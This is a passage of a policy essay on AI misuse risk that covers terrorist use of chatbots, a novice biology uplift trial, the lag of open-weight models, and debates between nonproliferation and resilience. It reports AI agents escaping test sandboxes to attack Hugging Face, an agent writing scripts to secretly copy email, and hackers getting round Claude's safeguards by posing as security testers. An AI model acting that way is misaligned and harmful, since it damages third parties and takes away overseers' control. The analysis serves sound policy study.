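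The overall pattern of attacks in Europe has not changed dramatically. EU governments reported 45 attacks in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, down from 58 in 2024. The 22 completed attacks killed six people. Stabbing, which requires no help from a chatbot, was the most common method, and most attackers acted alone or in small groups with simple weapons. However, the figures are too small for a modest effect of AI to be visible, and some foiled plots might have used it.

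More serious cases involve bombs. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He killed himself, and the blast lightly injured several others. Prosecutors said the man who bombed a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. According to CSIS, the investigators' charge sheet on a November 2025 bombing in Delhi reportedly states that the main accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to build an explosive rocket. He was linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the region.

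*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a sharp rise that year in terrorists' use of AI. In the plots it covers, people used commercial AI tools to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had collected more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

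That count includes mass violence without a clear political motive, and a link to a death doesn't mean that AI caused it. Some of the rise must reflect wider use of chatbots. Investigators also now routinely look for chat records.

Boko Haram is the best-documented case among organised groups. Juelich's 57 interviews covered both of its main factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. Before her study, most evidence about jihadists' use of AI came from their online posts, which were largely propaganda.

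Her interviewees described a formal system. Foreign jihadists held training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 ISWAP leaders and selected fighters. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member recalled that the instructors used a projector to demonstrate the tools. Both factions then set up specialist units. Ordinary fighters generally weren't allowed to use AI, so they passed questions up to commanders or to the units, which sent back advice.

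Besides asking about explosives, members used AI to identify captured equipment and help them repair weapons. One former fighter said that, on AI's advice, his group sent 20 men on some missions instead of 200, after 60 of the larger force died in an attack. If his account is right, the change was a real military improvement, but a good officer or a book on tactics could have given the same advice.

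Some of the AI's advice was bad, or the fighters applied it badly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who was more positive: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

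This is unusually direct evidence, but it comes from the memories of people who have left the group, and few outsiders can check it. Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives mainly 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. Either way, their experience was mostly with older models that had older protections.

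Jihadist groups differ in their enthusiasm for AI. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch described learning about AI as a religious duty for every Muslim. It later withdrew the religious label, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but kept the practical guidance. Al-Qaeda's networks are more cautious, according to NDTV's *Al-Qaida And ISIS Are Using AI Very Differently*. But DW reports that researchers who study al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali believe it has used AI to modify drones, though they did not present this as confirmed.

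### Does it make them more dangerous?

Evidence that a group uses AI doesn't establish uplift, the improvement AI gives it at a harmful task over the tools it already had. According to HSToday, Juelich didn't measure how much AI had improved Boko Haram's abilities or claim that it had enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Her interviewees did describe practical gains, including more powerful explosives. Boko Haram had been making effective bombs for years before ChatGPT existed, so AI may have made it somewhat better at something it already knew how to do.

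CSIS expects such modest gains to be typical. Terrorist groups work under pressure, with little time or money to experiment, so they prefer methods they know to work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. AI can organise information and answer follow-up questions, but it can't give an attacker experience, calm nerves or trustworthy accomplices. CSIS expects AI to raise the competence of less capable attackers more than it increases sophisticated attacks.

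That still matters, since many lone attackers fail through incompetence. A small increase in the share who succeed could kill more people every year, even if no single attack looked new. The increase would also be hard to detect in the statistics, which makes it harder for both sides of this argument to support their case.

Tests of AI models look more alarming. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses to 27 leading models. It judged that about a third of the answers gave useful help that a web search would not easily find. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the questions. Another 15 per cent of answers began with a refusal but then supplied the content, and a simple count would have recorded these as refusals.

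The safety rankings don't divide neatly between closed and open models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, while the two models without refusals and two from Mistral ranked lowest. In October 2026 the organisation shared further research in which three in five models failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

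Tech Against Terrorism calls its July results a conservative minimum because it asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. A persistent user might well get more. But an answer that looks helpful to an evaluator may be wrong, and a frightened amateur may be unable to use a correct one. These tests show what models will provide, but researchers would have to watch people try to use the answers to learn what they can do with them.

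### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instruction in the science, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

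Participants attempted five tasks with a harmless virus. Together, the tasks represent the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't pick a more flattering measure afterwards.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, a difference of one person means very little. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

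AI appeared to help more when the researchers measured partial progress. People with AI were more likely to start the tasks, and the share who reached each stage was higher with AI for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In the easiest core task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference.

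Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The model put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

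Their estimate for the core tasks as a whole was slightly lower, at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.32 would raise that to about 8.7 per cent, or about two more successes per hundred people. The interval ranges from roughly two fewer successes per hundred to nine more.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn from video than from text.

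### Why the trial doesn't settle the question for 2026

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Using the rates they observed instead, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

The trial also used older models. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 and got GPT-5 only in August. Companies have released several generations since. One of the trial's main findings was that the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required precise genetic design, so people with AI asked for their materials sooner but not more accurately. A newer model that made fewer such mistakes might help much more, or its users' limited manual skill might still hold them back.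 No comparable public trial has tested this.

How much AI helps depends on its users as much as on the model. The AI group had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of them never showed the models a picture, although they could have used pictures to ask about what they saw in the laboratory. The people who used AI most did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. Participants might have got more out of AI if they had worked as a team, with more practice and better instruction. Boko Haram's specialist units show that at least one terrorist group takes that kind of training seriously.

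Other features of the trial could make the danger look larger than it is. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist group would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters companies add to block dangerous biology questions. In that respect, the trial is a better guide to what someone could do with stolen or open weights than with an ordinary account.

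Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, but they did rule out, for their models and participants, that AI turns most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. This is useful because models had already beaten experts on written virology tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

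### What developers have concluded about their own models

Leading AI companies set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that trigger stronger protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic training to create a known threat. OpenAI first applied the matching protections to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help but was acting as a precaution. It also treats its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, according to the system card (safety report) it published with the model in February 2026.

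In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its model safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model hadn't reached the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's first judgement doesn't contradict the Boston trial, which tested unsupervised beginners. A team that already has scientists can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out good advice. The judgement is therefore most relevant to groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which are much rarer than young men who attack with knives. It is also the strongest reason to take the theft of weights seriously, since a thief would get the model without the protections that Anthropic relies on.

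Few outsiders can check these judgements because the companies keep many details of their tests secret. A company may have an incentive to make its product look safe or to make it look powerful. A precautionary label such as High also gives the public less information than a measured result would, since a company can apply it when its tests are inconclusive.

Some groups criticize the focus on biology. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) argues that AI developers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and misbehaving AI, and pay too little attention to how terrorists actually use their products. Tech Against Terrorism says the same of governments' security reviews of new models. Most recorded cases involve propaganda, planning and conventional explosives, which fall well below any of these thresholds.

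Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional. CSIS notes that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, and that the few that want them would still need expertise, funding and a laboratory. A company's threshold applies only to its own models, so Anthropic's precautions would not stop a group from getting similar help from another developer's open-weight model.

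## If capabilities spread anyway, what can denial achieve?

Chip controls and secure weights can slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but once any developer publishes the weights of a model with that capability, a terrorist group can download them. The value of denial then depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day since January, its researchers took the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of re-estimated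 scores. If it has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

Epoch thinks the true gap may be wider than its estimate of four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months.

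The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

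One of those simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten tries. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network has no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

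Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On a benchmark of flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This suggests a lag of about four months on this skill, though Anthropic ran the tests on a competitor's model. Epoch's cyber index gives a longer lag of 6 to 7 months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

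These estimates are for the largest open models, which need a server. Someone with only a gaming card has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

These figures don't show how much of the lag is due to denial. They come from a period when American chip controls were already in place, and Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. The lag also depends on the choices of a few companies, most of them Chinese, that publish strong models for free. If they stopped, terrorist groups would fall further behind without any new American rule. Chip controls on China therefore help indirectly against terrorism, because slowing those developers also slows improvement in the models anyone can download.

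### Falling compute needs

Chip controls weaken as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

Epoch's data show that the range is so wide because the answer depends heavily on which two models someone compares. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek V3 came out 21 months later, scored higher and took 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. But Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 with roughly an 86th of the compute. Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed.

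The rate matters a great deal for a fixed threshold such as the one in the American remote-access rule, which is about 750 H100s. If those chips need *T₀* to train a given model today, and the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *y* years they need

$$T = \frac{T_0}{r^{y}}$$

For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, *T₀* is about 10.7 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
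|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10.7 years | 3.6 years | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 10.7 years | 13 months | 39 days |
| 60-fold | 10.7 years | 65 days | About a day |

The rate in the last row is unlikely to last for two years. Even at the slowest rate, the threshold that now rules out such a model would allow it within a few years unless BIS kept lowering the threshold.

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger closed model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the developer never needs them. The closed model's owner has to spot the accounts doing it, which is hard if the questions look ordinary.

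A model distilled from another model's answers is usually worse than the original. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking. One plausible reason is that American models refuse many hacking questions, which leaves a copier with few examples to learn from. If so, model safeguards also slow the spread of dangerous skills to other developers.

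### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner starts from this fall in cost and distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems are at the time, and these always need enormous clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. That ability may be very expensive at first, but it soon becomes cheap. Preventing terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, so controls would have to cover more people and smaller computers every year.

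She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can warn power companies, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of outbreaks. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a related case for reducing the harm from a given level of spread while also trying to limit that spread.

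The lag figures show how tight the schedule is. If *D* is the number of months defenders need, *L* is the lag and *F* is how many months before the capability appeared somebody forecast it, then the period in which attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready is

$$E = \max(0,\; D - L - F)$$

Suppose a power company needs 12 months to replace vulnerable equipment. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, and there is no forecast, the company is exposed for 5 to 8 months. If testers had seen the capability coming six months ahead and the company had started then, it would be exposed for at most two months, and not at all if the lag were seven months. Delaying an open release by two months shortens the exposure as much as forecasting two months earlier. Toner supports both, and considers the current practice of keeping frontier models private for a while worthwhile.

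Mythos Preview tested the idea in practice. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, eventually about 200 organisations according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and its improved methods for directing them, so the defenders also needed time to learn how to use them.

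Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners but published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 of compute each. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so defenders who fix many bugs but ship the fixes slowly may help attackers. Firefox can update itself, but old hospital equipment often can't. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.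 On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says hospitals adapt more slowly than attackers, while Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say policymakers should reject nonproliferation and make their main strategy resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They return to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

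They object first that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If the weights leak, or someone finds a much cheaper way to train, the protection fails all at once, and a society that had counted on it would be less prepared. Resilience relies on several defences instead. Against fraudulent emails, for example, filters, browser warnings and staff training all work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Restricting models to a few companies would also mean that many products shared the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s.

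These critics also expect enforcement to become increasingly intrusive. They consider chip export controls a modest step, but think that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would require restrictions on open-weight models, licences for new releases and perhaps limits on where researchers can travel. They ask supporters to specify where they would stop. As a precedent, they cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

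Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right to contrast this with nuclear weapons, where they say governments didn't have to rebuild the regime every few years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Additional Protocol and Resolution 1540 each followed a failure of the existing rules, so governments have had to repair the nuclear system about once a decade. Controls on AI would need repairs much more often.

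Their evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years, that anyone could download them, and that they helped defenders more than attackers. Firefox's 423 fixes fit that history. But the older tools mostly found flaws, and a skilled person still had to build the attack, while GLM-5.3 can do both. In 2025 they said their view on cybersecurity would hold unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. The Firefox experiment shows one way it could change, at least where updates are slow.

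### What a few months can buy

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if nonproliferation can only gain a few months, the priority should be resilience. Supporters of denial can reply that a few months matter a lot when defenders have specific work to do. Using an AI model, Mozilla did 14 months' worth of security fixes in one month. If attackers had received the same model on the same day, they could have exploited those bugs before anyone fixed them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access can help in the short run.

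Some attacks are difficult to defend against at any price. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but the first covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, even though governments spent billions. A four-month buffer would have ended well before that, and nobody can make a vaccine in advance for a virus that a terrorist hasn't yet designed. Broader defences such as masks, ventilation and outbreak detection can be ready beforehand, but they mostly reduce the damage rather than prevent it.

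Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker who has advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out a biological attack. Governments can make these harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also work against terrorists who don't use AI. But screening DNA orders is itself a form of denial. It relies on suppliers refusing to sell a physical product, so it is closer to controlling fissile material than a rule about model weights is.

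Hendrycks and colleagues also present denial as a way to gain time to build resilience. Toner reads their paper as a plan to indefinitely prevent misusable models from spreading, and their proposal to track every high-end chip does look permanent. She adds that many other advocates, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, much as she does.

### Where they still disagree

Most people in this debate could accept a short delay combined with serious preparation. They disagree about what to do if the delay ends and the defences aren't ready. For example, an open-weight developer might be about to publish a model that gives expert help with dangerous viruses while DNA screening still has gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban the release. Toner favours holding such models back for a while, but she doesn't think a ban could last. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on closing the gaps in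 screening. The Boston laboratory trial showed that it is still uncertain how much such a model would help an attacker, and anyone who thinks the help would be small has little reason to accept a ban.

They also disagree about who bears the burden. A ban restricts developers and honest users, including defenders. The June 2026 directive that cut foreign nationals off from Mythos 5 also denied it to foreign security researchers who might have used it to fix software. Preparation costs taxpayers and hospitals money and needs action from many agencies at once.

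Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is why governments neglect it. A president can restrict a company with an order, while better hospital security takes legislation, budgets and years of work. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported at the time that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. Supporters of denial can say that a government this slow needs every extra month it can get, though critics can reply that it would probably waste them.

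## Do rogue states and terrorists account for most AI risk?

Critics of the nonproliferation proposals say that the largest risks come from the companies and governments that build and run the strongest AI systems. These builders already have the chips and weights, so restricting access to them doesn't restrain the builders. Governments have limited time and political capital, and one that devotes most of both to restricting access will neglect the more dangerous actors.

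People who hold part of this argument are easier to find than people who hold all of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about the people building AI. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he asked a conference in November 2026 how people could "retain power forever" over machines far more powerful than themselves. Kahn and Horowitz, writing in AI Frontiers, think nuclear-style governance takes time away from more practical work, but they would use that time for standards and existing regulators, not for restraining the leading developers.

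Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that nonproliferation distracts from better defences. But they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They worry more about people and organisations using AI to concentrate power, watch others and widen inequality.

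So the builders could be dangerous either by losing control of their systems or by using them to dominate everyone else. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of claims. Eight speakers blamed human misuse rather than autonomous AI, while seven feared that AI would let a few organisations or states control whole populations. These counts are small and don't come from a poll. The misuse they describe includes surveillance and manipulation, which governments and companies are better placed to carry out than terrorists.

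### The developers' own agents

The best evidence for the critique comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. It ran the models as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents got out and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that most of the agents ran on IM1, an unreleased research prototype. They used exposed passwords and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and gained full control of one.

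METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and in August reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its side. The intruders reached some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, but OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data or services.

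Controls on rogue actors could not have prevented this. OpenAI had bought its chips legally and trained the models itself, and it had no dishonest customer to screen out.

Other incidents were similar. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that a malicious software package from one of those models had run on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent got online from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

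California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times (Katz 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The count comes from OpenAI's own reports to Bonta's office, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One allegation is that OpenAI's models got non-public data from Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

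The penalties Bonta wants for California are small, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them, about the price of one eight-chip server. A court could count violations differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from misconduct.

### How much do the incidents show?

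Russell calls what happened at OpenAI "significant loss of control events". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July attack fit that definition for several days, until OpenAI noticed and contained the agents.

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by an employee of a security company, offers a less dramatic reading. Developers told the models to stay within certain limits, but the surrounding networks allowed more. In some tests, a configuration error left a route to the internet open, while the model had been told that everything it saw was a simulation. On this reading, the remedy is better network security rather than a new science of controlling machines. Developers would still be responsible for that security, so most of the critique still applies.

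People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for rogue AI. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The three organisations traced the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

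The 2026 incidents have killed nobody. Tech Against Terrorism links its public cases of AI-assisted violence to more than 70 deaths, though AI may have caused few of them. Judged by the harm so far, the developers' agents don't look like the greater danger. The critique depends on what stronger systems might do after a similar failure.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei knows the models well, and admitting this doesn't obviously help his company. But it is one person's estimate, and the first six months haven't passed.

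In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were less worried. They expected companies to test a system where mistakes matter little before trusting it with anything important, so dangerous behaviour would show up early. The Hugging Face attack began in that kind of test, in which nobody had given the agents access to outside systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor also said the main defence against misaligned AI should be ordinary security at the places it might attack, and Hugging Face did discover the break-in before OpenAI knew about it.

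### An attack from a leading AI power

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

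The hackers persuaded Claude to help by posing as staff of a security firm running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical details needed to verify its account.

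China has the world's second-strongest AI industry and isn't a "rogue actor" as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term. The case therefore supports critics who say that the most capable attackers are the leading powers. Threatening to sabotage data centres doesn't address everyday spying like this either, because the threat is meant to stop a bid for superintelligence.

The case also supports one part of the nonproliferation plan. The hackers used Anthropic's model on the American company's own servers, so customer checks and monitoring were the relevant defences, and Anthropic banned the accounts when it noticed them. Better model safeguards would work against a spy agency's account as well as a terrorist's.

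### Pressure to keep up

Competition makes failures like OpenAI's more likely and harder to correct. A developer that stops work to improve its security alone bears the loss and may fall behind, while everyone shares the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, some of whom named race pressure and the advantage of being first as causes of the most severe risks.

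Officials cite the same pressure as a reason not to slow down. In May 2025 a *New York Times* interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Amodei concludes from the same rivalry that companies and governments should agree to slow down together.

A piece in Hindustan Times complains that AI companies keep calling for a slower pace but never seem to follow through. That is slightly too harsh, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. But that was a modest pause after agents had broken into another company.

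Hendrycks and colleagues share this fear of racing. They recall that Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that in an AI race, leaders who think losing would be unbearable might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of disaster, at least 33,000 times Compton's limit.

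Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safety competition between countries will be so severe. They argue that accidents mostly hurt the place that allowed them, so each government has its own reason to regulate. They compare AI accidents to nuclear power plant accidents, which set off no race between countries and provoked a strong public backlash. This argument is weaker for AI agents, which can do harm elsewhere. OpenAI's agents harmed another company and, if Bonta's allegations are true, also got into government sites across the Pacific.

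### Placing the danger abroad

Another criticism is that talk of rogue states does harm even when the rules are mild. If people think the danger is foreign, they may accept racing, secrecy and concentrated power at home as protection against it. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, makes part of this argument. It warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. It prefers to compare AI with nuclear winter, a chain of disruptions that no country can keep outside its borders.

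In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine, apparently to help American monitors learn to detect Soviet plutonium production. The wind carried it over nearby towns, exposing American citizens to radiation, and the government kept the release secret until 1986.

Something similar could happen with AI, though there is little evidence so far. If companies guard their strongest models as state secrets, outside researchers will find it harder to discover faults in them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when only a few companies can build leading models, only those companies' staff have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. AI companies' threat reports also mostly describe foreign operations and rarely mention the American government. This may be because American agencies don't misuse these models, or because companies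 don't look for such cases or don't publish them.

Hendrycks and colleagues invite this criticism when they say that stopping chip smuggling keeps decisions "in the hands of more responsible states". Someone has to decide which states are more responsible, and a government is likely to count itself among them.

But they oppose most of what the critics fear. They reject a secret American project to build superintelligence because satellites would detect it and China would try to stop it. They also reject security strict enough to keep out a superpower, because it would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, which they call self-destructive. They also warn that a government with sole control of superintelligence could use it to run a permanent surveillance state.

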